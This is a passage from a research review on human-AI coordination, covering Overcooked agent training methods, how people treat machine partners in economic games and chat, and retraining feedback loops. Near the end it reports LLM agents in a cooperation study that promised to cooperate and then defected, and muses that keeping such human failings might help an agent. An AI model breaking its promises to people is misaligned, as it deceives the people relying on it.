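Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted people's actions in games with agents, using cross-entropy, the loss that cloning minimises, averaged over all those games. The training and test proxies predicted the actions reasonably well, and the self-play and population-trained agents predicted them poorly. To keep individual bad predictions from dominating the average, the researchers raised any probability below 0.001 for the action a person took to 0.001, which caps the loss at 6.9 per step. The cap helped the self-play and population-trained agents most, so it does not explain the proxies'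 better scores.

The comparison shows that a model cloned from human pairs predicts a live partner better than a copy of the agent does. It does not show how much accuracy this proxy lost when people switched from human partners to agents, because the paper gives no matching figure for games between two people. A much lower prediction loss on held-out human-human recordings would mean that the proxy became less accurate after the switch, while an equal loss would mean that it did not.

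Even that figure would not distinguish state shift, such as more long standoffs in the ring, from response change. A researcher would have to compare the same situations in both sets of games, and 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen may not contain enough matching situations.

### Human data or just a less predictable partner

The human-trained agent may have done well mainly because its training proxy was noisy, rather than because the proxy imitated people. The noise, which came partly from built-in random steps, led the agent into many situations that self-play never reaches, and any noisy partner might have done the same. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility and gave two reasons for doubting it.

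Population-based training should make an agent more robust, but it had not helped. However, the population had only three agents, and Strouse and colleagues suspect that these had become too alike. In their own experiments, a population of 32 did significantly better than self-play.

The other came from agents that planned instead of learning. A planner that recalculates the best joint plan at every step cannot fail merely because a situation is unfamiliar. Its score with the test proxy still fell far below what was possible, largely because it planned for a partner who moved without delay. This is better evidence that wrong assumptions about the partner lower scores even when unfamiliar situations are not the problem, but it comes from only two kitchens and from a proxy rather than people. An accurate model of the partner also made a large difference. A planner with an exact model of the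 test proxy did well, while one that used a model of the training proxy often got caught in loops with the test proxy and scored little or nothing.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the noise explanation with a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs depending on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob can guess correctly without any agreement with Alice. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs lit by the buttons his own Alice had settled on. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

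They then tested the idea in Carroll's kitchens. Ten self-play agents played in every possible pairing, and the researchers saved every tenth situation that came up. Each agent then continued training, with its games starting from these saved situations. It still trained only with copies of itself, so the ten agents could not develop shared habits. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. Before the change, agents with unfamiliar partners scored 118 points below their self-play score in Coordination Ring, 61 below in Forced Coordination and 104 below in Counter Circuit. Afterwards, the gaps were 71, 8 and 44 points.

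Gessler and colleagues conclude that such failures come largely from poor coverage of situations. That explanation fits Forced Coordination well, but most of the gap remained in Coordination Ring, where the players have to settle on a direction. The test also included no people. In Cramped Room, separately trained self-play agents played together with almost no trouble (257 points against 259), although live people in 2019 did better there with the human-trained agent. The two projects trained their agents differently, so the contrast only suggests that agents that play well together may still be poor partners for a person.

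Carroll and colleagues had proposed training a single agent on a great many kitchens as a more direct test. Six years later, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) did this with a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> different kitchens. The agent meets a vast range of situations in self-play, so it doesn't need varied partners. With live people, it scored higher than an agent from population-based training, and participants rated it above the leading methods.

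*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had already examined both explanations together. It trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately incompatible habits, such as moving in opposite directions round the ring. With live players, this was the only agent to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner (p = .045). The researchers then asked whether its strength came from learning humanlike habits or from encountering more situations, and they found evidence of both. The noise explanation therefore explains a good part of the 2019 result, but not all of it.

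### Training without human data

If an agent benefits mainly from training in varied situations, it might not need recordings at all. Strouse and colleagues, a DeepMind group, tested this with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents in self-play that differed only in their random starting point, and saved each one at the beginning, halfway through and at the end of its training. This gave them 96 partners, some of which went clockwise and some anticlockwise, and many of which played badly. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn from this pool, whose behaviour stayed fixed.

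In the live study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of agents and earned 10 cents for every dish served. The fictitious co-play agent delivered more dishes with them than agents trained with a cloned human proxy (t(1707) = 7.8), population play (t = 8.2) or self-play (t = 12.3), each with p < .001. People also preferred it to the agent trained with the proxy, though the preference was barely significant (p = .047). The older result held up in part, as the agent trained with the proxy again beat self-play with live people but no longer delivered significantly more dishes than the population-trained agent, which now came from a population of 32. People still preferred the agent trained with the proxy to the population-trained one (p = .003).

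The cloned proxy was trained on less data than in 2019, because Strouse and colleagues collected five recordings per kitchen and divided them between the training and test proxies. Their cloned models scored higher than Carroll's in three kitchens and lower in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. So the study shows that a well-designed pool of artificial partners beats a single clone made from a handful of recordings, but not what a larger or better-used set of recordings would have achieved.

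The agent needed the weak partners in its training pool. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with only the 32 finished partners, its average deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with the test proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner that acted at random. Live people also did far worse with it. The finished partners already had different habits, so that kind of variety was not enough. The researchers also noticed that people hardly move compared with agents. An agent trained with half-trained partners often meets one that stands still, which rarely happens in self-play. This supports the idea that the 2019 recordings had helped partly by giving the agent a slow and fallible partner.

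### The tomato soup that nobody practised

Strouse and colleagues pointed out that their method could produce poor partners if people approach a task differently from how its reward encourages. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen where this happens. The two recipes are three onions or three tomatoes, and a mixed soup earns nothing. The tomatoes are far away, so a pair earns the most by cooking onion soup, and every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only that. The agent trained with this pool never practised with a partner that cooked tomato soup. When its partner put tomatoes into the pot, it added onions and ruined the soup.

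Yu and colleagues kept the artificial pool but trained half of its partners on hidden rewards, which gave random weights to events such as picking up a tomato or putting an onion into a pot. They proved that any fixed way of playing could result from some hidden reward, but the proof doesn't cover people who adapt. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the new agent averaged 277.9 points per game, compared with 15.6 for the fictitious co-play agent.

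The difference was much smaller with people. Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, and let them try out the agents freely before asking them to score as high as they could. They slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with a partner so fast that they could contribute little. In the scoring games, the three older kinds of agent averaged 0.37 to 0.41 wrong additions to tomato pots, compared with 0.21 for the new agent. Only the new agent ever added a tomato correctly, which it did 1.41 times on average. With people who cooked onions, it scored about 340, compared with 344 for fictitious co-play, so being able to cook either soup barely lowered its score.

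A scripted partner keeps bringing tomatoes whatever happens, but a person who wants points can switch to onions. Yu and colleagues note that players told to aim for a high score may just adapt to the agent, so the score may not show that they gave up what they would have liked to do. The researchers therefore also had people rank the agents after playing freely, and treated those rankings as the more basic measure. People preferred the new agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring.

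The method needs no recordings but relies on designers to think of the right preferences. They chose the list of events and the possible weights, including a large positive weight for tomatoes. If people had cared about something outside the list, such as keeping the counters clear, none of the partners would have been trained to do so. Recordings can contain preferences that no designer thought of.

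### What a single proxy averages away

A cloned proxy can still lose those preferences. Suppose half of the recorded players always go clockwise round a ring and the other half always go anticlockwise. A single model without memory learns to choose either direction with equal probability at the starting point, so it may change direction between trips, which none of the recorded players did. An agent that practises with it learns that its partner's first trip does not predict the second.

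Yu and colleagues compared Carroll's proxies with the recorded people on two measures: each player's share of the onions put into pots and share of the deliveries. The people varied widely, from those who did most of the cooking to those who did most of the serving. The proxies covered only a narrow part of this range.

Testing with proxies can fail to show which agent works better with live people. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-preference agent and its strongest rival, which was trained with a pool of partners chosen for varied behaviour, scored about the same when paired with proxies, at about 107 and 110 points. With live people, the hidden-preference agent scored over 155 and the rival about 134. People and the hidden-preference agent also passed onions across the central counter more often, a strategy that needs a cooperative partner.

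Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to keep the differences between players. Their model reads a whole recorded game and compresses the player's style into a short list of numbers, $z$. A second part of the model predicts the player's next action from $z$ and what the player has seen and done so far. To create a training partner, the researchers draw a value of $z$ and hold it for one game, which gives a partner with a consistent style. The agent then learns the policy $\pi$ that maximises

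$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[V(\pi, \mu_z)\big],$$

where $\mu_z$ is the partner with style $z$ and $V$ is the expected total reward of the pair. Blending recorded styles can also produce partners that nobody recorded.

Liang and colleagues found in tests with live people that human data worked better than simulated partners, especially in a new and more complex kitchen, which they describe as contrary to past results. Strouse and colleagues had compared artificial partners with a single proxy cloned from a few recordings, so the two findings are compatible if much of the value of recordings comes from the differences between players. Liang and colleagues' method also improved agents that had learned from artificial partners alone. It can fit its model of partners to artificial ones first, then use a small number of human recordings to steer the model towards humanlike styles. But each partner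 the model simulates still has a fixed style during a game, apart from any changes the recordings contain, so it cannot reproduce how a person changes after discovering the particular agent's habits.

### Live studies since 2025

Researchers still use cloned proxies, but many recent studies add live players. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its agents with both. Scores with its 40 live participants were generally lower than scores between agents, which the paper attributes to participants' varying experience with the game. It also counted collisions per delivery and asked participants how fluently the pair worked together, because a team score does not show whether a person spent the game stepping out of the agent's way.

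Many of these studies give people little time to learn an agent's habits and use them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played a single game of 200 steps with each of six agents. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) gave 40 people one round per agent. Such short trials are suitable for ranking agents by how well they work with strangers. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 steps, partly to see how well the pair adapts within a game. *CooT* (2025) gave each of its 36 participants eight shorter games with each agent, including a plain cloned agent. Longer contact may change which agent performs best, because a predictable agent becomes easier to work around.

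*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) teamed a single agent with either one or two people. In a team with two people, each person can adapt to both the agent and the other person, which recordings of human pairs cannot show.

A high team score may also come from a partner that people dislike. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found this in a different game, where a person and an agent catch moving targets for a shared score. One of their five rule-based agents chose targets without regard to the person's plans. It individually scored more points than any other agent, and when targets were scarce, its team also scored slightly higher than the others. Yet people chose it in only 20% of pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when there were many. They tended to choose agents whose scores were closer to their own. Mayer and colleagues take this as a sign that people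 want to make a meaningful contribution.

People may also take on different jobs when their partner is an agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) presents software for running such experiments in a web browser and includes two Overcooked studies, one with human pairs and one pairing people with an agent. The human pairs improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. With the agent, scores stayed level, but people seemed more inclined to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to their partner. A proxy cloned from the human pairs would therefore do more of the onion work than these players did, and comparing team scores would not reveal the error. The delivery counts don't show why people changed jobs. They may have delivered more because the agent kept the pots full and a soup was usually waiting, which would be a state shift, or because they wanted the final step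 for themselves when their partner was a machine.

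## How people act when they think their partner is a machine

The Overcooked players who delivered the dishes and left the onions to the agent may have been reacting to full pots, or to believing that their partner was a machine. Only the second would be a belief effect. In the earlier notation, a belief effect is the difference between $\sigma(b \mid h, \beta_{\text{machine}}, m)$ and $\sigma(b \mid h, \beta_{\text{person}}, m)$, where the history $h$ and the memories $m$ are the same in both.

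### Separating the label from the behaviour

The simplest way to measure a belief effect is to tell people whether their partner is a person or a machine and ask for a decision before the partner has done anything. If nobody learns any results until the end, people can react only to what they were told about their partner, but this design measures only opening moves.

Once the partner starts acting, it has to behave the same way whether it is labelled a human or a machine. A Wizard of Oz study does this by deceiving participants, which economists usually avoid. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes a method without that deception, in which the partner really is a machine but plays as people do. The researchers trained a classifier on games between people to predict a player's choice from personal characteristics. They then drew an imaginary person from the same distribution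 of characteristics and had the machine make the choice predicted for that person. This works for a single opening move in a simple game, but it would be much harder to build a program that could pass for the recorded players throughout a game of Overcooked.

Researchers can also vary the label and the partner's qualities independently. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, 400 US residents played a trust game with a partner who was either a human or an AI agent, high or low in warmth, and high or low in competence. About 50 people played in each of the eight combinations.

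Crossing label with behaviour is useful because their effects may not simply add up. Suppose that 10% of setters shorten their commands to a skilled solver they think is human, and 15% do so if they think the same solver is a machine. With a clumsy solver, the figures are 20% and 50%. The difference between a skilled "human" and a clumsy "machine" is then 40 percentage points. The label alone accounts for 5 of these points and clumsiness alone for 10, while the other 25 appear only when the two are combined. An experiment that varied only the label of a skilled solver would find a belief effect of 5 points, when the effect with a real, clumsy agent would be 30.

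### A guessing game against chatbots

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested the effect of the label with a p-beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. That target can never be higher than about 67, so it makes no sense to choose a higher number. But if nobody does, the target can't be higher than about 44, and so on down to zero. Most people stop after a few steps of this reasoning. How low a number they choose depends partly on how many steps they expect their opponents to take.

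In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player game of choosing numbers, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, two chatbots based on large language models (LLMs). They saw no results until the end of the session. They chose 29 on average against students and 23 against the chatbots (p = .004). The number of students who chose zero rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although the three players would split the prize if they all chose the same number, whatever it was.

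In fact, both models chose 50. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, so the students who expected flawless reasoning and chose zero still won. Hearing only that they had won would not have corrected their belief.

The game separates the effect of the label from that of the opponents' behaviour, but not from that of the order of play. Everyone played against students first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they had had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against students was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages falls to 4.1 points and is no longer significant (p = .153), and the rise in zeros is only marginally significant (5.6% to 16.7%, p = .066). The instructions also described the opponents as "advanced language models", which may have suggested that they would reason well.

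Half of the students chose lower numbers against the chatbots, by 18.2 points on average, but 37.7% chose higher ones, by 7.3 points on average. A correction that moved every simulated player in the same direction would therefore be wrong for more than a third of them.

### Trust, fairness and coordination with ChatGPT

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,905 people recruited online played five games. The sample was fairly representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender and education. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a participant, who received the money, so being stingy with ChatGPT also left a person with less money. In four of the six versions, players gave one answer to use if a person had made the partner's decision and another to use if ChatGPT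 had. They got no feedback between games.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. In the trust game, the first player can send 2 units, which the experimenter triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best if the other player also cooperates and worst if they don't. In the coordination game, players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five.

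| Decision | Partner's decision made by a person | Partner's decision made by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: players who send money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: players who cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: players who pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
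| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

The last difference is tiny (p = .027), but the others are all significant at p < .001. Dvorak and colleagues' index of how much players' choices contribute to payoffs fell from an average of 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. That drop is modest, but it isolates the effect of belief, because ChatGPT's actual choices could not influence the players. However, asking the same person for both answers side by side may encourage her to make them different.

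Players' distrust was partly mistaken. A January 2023 version of ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, so a player would have earned 8 units by cooperating with it and 5 by playing safe. In the coordination game, however, it rarely chose the most popular planet, so players had some reason to doubt that it would.

Dvorak and colleagues also studied a group of players who did not know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding. These players expected many others to hand their decisions to ChatGPT, yet they acted much as people did with a human partner (0.71 on the payoff index). This would help a cloned agent only while its partner stayed unsure, and mistakes such as carrying off an aeroplane when asked for a robot would soon reveal that it is a machine.

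The effect also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person made one choice in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. Americans cooperated less with an AI agent than with a person, but people in Japan cooperated with both equally. The players chose independently and without communicating, so the label is again the likely reason Americans treated the two differently. A correction estimated from American players could therefore make a model of Japanese players less accurate.

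### Whether different norms explain the gap

People may cooperate less with machines because they apply different social norms to them. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people in the UK and the US. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were, and the researchers coded the ratings from −1 to 1. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so they had a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate rather than their own opinion.

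In the UK experiment, 1,153 people rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in each of the 11 possible whole-pound splits between the person in charge of the money and a recipient. Half were told that an LLM made the decision on behalf of the person in charge. Everyone rated the same splits, so the label was again the only difference. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, so the norm in its strict sense did not change. But people rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when an LLM had chosen them. The largest difference was 0.21, for giving the recipient £4, and the difference for the equal split was 0.20.

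These ratings concern how a machine should treat people. The second experiment came closer to the cooperation gap, which concerns how people treat machines. In it, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They found it more acceptable for a person to reject an LLM's offer than a human's, but only if the offer was generous (6 or more out of 10). The difference was not significant for stingy offers, which are the ones people usually reject. When a person made the offer, the ratings were about the same whether an LLM or a human rejected it.

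The results show that people judge the same act differently when a machine does it. They are weaker evidence that this difference in judgment causes the gap in cooperation, because the participants never played the games. A stronger test would be to collect ratings and choices from the same people and check whether those who rated humans and machines most differently also cooperated least with machines.

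### When people know they are training an AI

People can also change their behaviour because of what they believe about the recording. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play an ultimatum game in which they decided whether to accept offers from other participants or an AI. The researchers told only some players that their choices would train an AI to make offers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6.

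Players who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though each rejection cost them money. They did this whether or not they could benefit from the AI's training. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also reported that people give up earnings to teach an AI to be fair.

Treiman and colleagues then invited people back for a second session and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still played differently from those who hadn't. The researchers interpret this as habit, though some players may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices. Players' motives in the first session are also uncertain, because the researchers did not ask about them. Kool suggests that players may not have been thinking about the AI's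 future, and that the instruction may just have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers.

Whatever the motive, the result is a problem for any recording whose participants know its purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people normally accept $3 out of $10 in 80% of cases, but only in 60% when they think they are training an AI. A proposer who offers $3 keeps $7 if it is accepted, so she earns an average of $5.60 with ordinary players and $4.20 with players who think they are training an AI. If both groups always accept an equal split, offering one earns her $5 with either. An AI that learned to maximise its earnings with a human proxy cloned from the second group would therefore offer $5, although offering $3 would earn it more with ordinary players.

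This effect may be present in both recorded human-human policies, $\pi^*$ and $\sigma_{\text{rec}}$, before any agent takes part. A solver who knows that a program will copy her may put the toys down more neatly than usual, and a setter may avoid vague requests. Neat solving is probably good for an agent meant to solve helpfully, but careful instructions leave that agent less prepared for setters who aren't thinking about its training. They also make a human proxy less realistic, because a proxy should act as people do in ordinary use.

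Because the effect persists, it is hard to measure with the same people. Someone who has just recorded training data may carry the changed behaviour into a comparison round. It is safer to assign different people to the two instructions and recruit new people to test the agent afterwards.

### How people write to language models

A setter's beliefs can affect her wording as well as her choices. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human service staff with messages they sent to LLM chatbots. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The first two differences were highly significant, and the third was barely significant (p = .038). The messages did not differ significantly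 in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

In the 1980s, Guindon and her colleagues had found the reverse, that students wrote more formally when they believed they were writing to a computer. The tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast makes sense if people then expected a computer to need full sentences and people now expect a chatbot to handle fragments. If so, recordings of how people address machines will go out of date as expectations change.

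The messages come from real customer service, where customers were not randomly assigned to a person or a chatbot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what customers believed. Those who reached a person may have had different problems, and they may also have remembered earlier chatbots. An experiment that Zhang and Yu review comes closer to isolating belief. It used a chat service that combined people and software, and either disclosed or concealed the people's involvement. Users who knew people were involved wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made.

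Zhang and Yu then tested whether better training could handle the difference in style. They trained a small language model to identify what a customer wanted, using about 13,000 opening messages from chats between people, and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also had Claude rewrite the training messages in a blunt style and in an elaborate one. In their example of the blunt style, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?"

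Training on the original messages and both rewritten sets raised accuracy by 2.9%, in relative terms, over training on the originals alone. Training on only the blunt messages lowered it by 2.6%, and training on only the elaborate ones lowered it by 1.8%. Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting customers' messages into the style of human-human chats before passing them to the unchanged model. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting lost details that mattered.

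They conclude that training on varied styles works better than imitating one style or cleaning up the input. However, the combined set was three times as large as the others, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. The blunt rewrites also exaggerated the difference in style. They lowered the vocabulary score by 12.8%, while the real difference between the two kinds of message was 1.4%. More realistic blunt messages might have worked better on their own. All the tests used messages to chatbots, so they don't show how much the change of style had reduced accuracy.

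*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that, across eight languages, people adopt their partner's vocabulary and use of small words, such as pronouns and articles, about as much with LLMs as with other people. The LLMs adapted to their users far more than people adapt to each other. Bhatt and Rios (2021) had found that people adapted differently to bots, but those bots often gave incoherent replies. The 2026 paper suggests that this kind of adaptation is largely unconscious and works as usual once a machine writes coherently. If so, people in the earlier study were responding to how the bots behaved rather than to their being machines.

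The two findings are compatible. People may leave out "please" because they see no need to be polite to software, and still adopt its words without noticing.

### From single decisions to longer interaction

Most of the money games are single decisions without feedback, and many put the players' interests in conflict. Dvorak and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold in repeated interactions, where people could discover that they were wrong about the AI. In Overcooked, by contrast, both players get the same points for every soup, so neither can be generous or stingy toward the other.

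This is a good reason not to apply the ultimatum results to Overcooked, but the coordination game is a closer match. As in Overcooked, both players always earn the same, and a player does worse only if she misjudges what her partner will do. Choosing a planet is like choosing a direction in Coordination Ring, and the stag hunt resembles fetching the last onion and counting on the partner to bring a plate. Players who doubt that an agent will do its part may do both jobs themselves, and recordings of human pairs would contain less of this. One-shot games can show that people start with such doubts, but not how long the doubts last.

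*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence from repeated play. At the University of Osaka in March 2026, 78 people bargained over 100 points in each of ten rounds. One player made an offer, the other could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a last offer. Each rejection reduced the value of the points. A third of the participants bargained with each other, and the rest bargained with the language model GPT-5.4. For half of those who bargained with the model, its points could be paid to another participant.

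At the start of a round, people offered other people 41.7 points on average and offered the model 38.2 (p < .001). They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people and 9 of 130 to the model. Only the label can affect the first offer of the first round, because the partner hasn't done anything yet. By the later rounds, players also know how earlier partners behaved, so the average over ten rounds reflects both the label and that experience. Each set of 130 offers came from only 26 people, so it is weaker evidence than 130 independent decisions would be.

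Opening offers fell over the ten rounds, whether the partner was human or AI. The gap between the two did not disappear, and Fu and colleagues found no significant change in it, though with so few participants they could easily have missed a gradual narrowing.

People accepted 85.3% of unequal offers below 50 points from other people and 86.0% from the model, a null result. But the model almost always offered 40, while people's offers varied. After adjusting for the size of the offer, Fu and colleagues found that in the last five rounds people became less willing to accept such offers from a person than from the model. They suggest that people increasingly saw a human's low offer as deliberate. If so, the difference developed through experience.

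When the model's points could go to another participant, people accepted 97.6% of its unequal offers, although their own opening offers to it hardly changed (38.3 points). The researchers had told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to infer that the same rule applied to others. People can apparently care more about who benefits from a machine's success than about whether their partner is a machine.

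General experience with chatbots does not seem to remove the effect. In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, but this experience did not significantly reduce the difference in payoffs. In Osaka, 86% of participants used it regularly. However, people who are familiar with chatbots may still not know how a particular partner plays.

What a machine says and does can lead people to cooperate with it as much as they would with a person. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played games in which they could communicate with their partner before deciding whether to cooperate. The researchers gave LLM agents a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as they did with other people. Like the human players, these agents sometimes promised to cooperate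 and then didn't. An agent cloned from recordings might therefore benefit from keeping some human failings, if they lead its partner to treat it more like the people in the recordings.

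## How people and agents adapt to each other over repeated play

A person's general beliefs about machines matter most before she has seen the particular agent act. After a few rounds in the Playroom, a setter may know that the agent takes the nearest white toy, and she can plan around that. The agent may change too, either because it reacts to her earlier actions or because its developers retrain it on records of live use. Co-adaptation means that person and agent each change their behaviour in response to the other over time. The definition in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* also covers changes in mental models, such as what each party expects of the other.

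### Who changes, and how quickly

Often only the person adapts. The Overcooked players who learned to stay out of the top right corner, for example, were playing with agents whose policies were fixed. When an agent trains with a cloned proxy, only the agent adapts, because the proxy never learns. In co-adaptation, the person and the agent both learn, so changes in one alter what the other has to learn.

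People and agents adapt to each other on several timescales. Within an episode, an agent with memory can react to what its partner has just done without changing its policy, because the policy acts on a growing history. Across episodes, people remember earlier rounds, and some agents can too. Across retrained versions, developers replace the policy. A person may learn an agent's habits in minutes, while a new version may take weeks to arrive. By then, the person may have formed habits suited to the old version.

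### A retraining loop with numbers

In this invented example, two players work side by side on a production line. Let $h$ be how far above a slow reference pace the person works, and let $m$ be the same measure for her partner. In this section, these letters stand for actions, not for history and memory. The person does best at $h = 1 + 0.5m$, because a faster partner gives her more to do. An agent in the partner's place does best at $m = 0.5h$.

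In the recordings, her human partner kept to the reference pace, so $m = 0$ and $h = 1$. Developers clone a proxy that always works at pace 1 and train an agent with it. The agent learns to play 0.5. A live person reacts by speeding up to 1.25, a pace that appears in none of the recordings. The developers then retrain the agent on the live data, and the person reacts again.

| Agent version | Person's pace in the training data | Agent's pace | Live person's pace |
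|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 0.656 | 1.328 |
| Limit | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

To see why the loop settles, write $b$ for the slope of the person's response and $c$ for the slope of the agent's. If $h_k$ is the person's pace in the data for one version, her pace with that version is

$$h_{k+1} = 1 + bc\,h_k.$$

The pace stops changing only at $h^* = 1/(1-bc)$. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by $bc$, since $h_{k+1} - h^* = bc\,(h_k - h^*)$. Here $bc = 0.25$, and the pair settles at $h = 4/3$ and $m = 2/3$.

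The loop converges whenever the product of the slopes has an absolute value below 1. With slopes of 1.5 and 1, the person's pace goes from 1 to 2.5 to 4.75 and keeps rising until someone reaches a physical limit. If the agent instead slows down when the person speeds up, with a slope of −1, the product is −1.5. The person's pace then goes from 1 to −0.5 to 1.75 to −1.625, in swings that keep growing. In both cases, each version of the agent fits its training data perfectly but is further from its live partner than the previous version was.

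### Models that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops. In their opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and so charges more interest, which raises the risk. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the phenomenon as distribution shift caused by deploying the model.

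Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. Retraining on the data produced by the current model gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters, $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's slope changes with the parameters or the data. The production line fits this theory if the agent minimises $\tfrac12(m - 0.5h)^2$. Then $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \beta = 1$,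 so the theorem guarantees that each retraining at least halves the gap. The gap actually shrinks to a quarter of its previous size, but the guarantee is weaker because it also covers less favourable losses. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$, retraining still converges for some losses, but Perdomo and colleagues construct others for which it never does.

A stable model, meaning one that retraining no longer changes, isn't necessarily the best one. "Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin that becomes more biased the more confidently the model predicts it. Suppose the likelier side comes up with probability $0.7 + 0.2\theta$, and the model predicts $0.5 + \theta$. Retraining moves $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248 and settles at 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the side does come up 75% of the time. But the squared error is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$, where the model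 predicts 83% and the side comes up only 77% of the time. The overconfident model has lower error because it makes the coin easier to predict. Similarly, a developer who picks whichever agent predicts its live partners best may end up with one that makes people more predictable, whether or not it helps them.

The theory of performative prediction assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which may not hold when people remember earlier interactions. People who have used version 1 of an agent for a month may treat version 2 differently from people who start with version 2. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews extensions that are closer to interactive agents. In one, inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the model, which changes its later effects. In another, a deployed policy changes how its environment responds, and retraining still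 converges if the environment isn't too sensitive to the policy.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the loss has a single well-defined minimum, which is rarely true for neural networks. With finite data, the number of examples its guarantee requires grows exponentially with the dimension of each data point. The theorem therefore explains what makes a loop unstable, but it can't guarantee stability for an agent that handles images and text.

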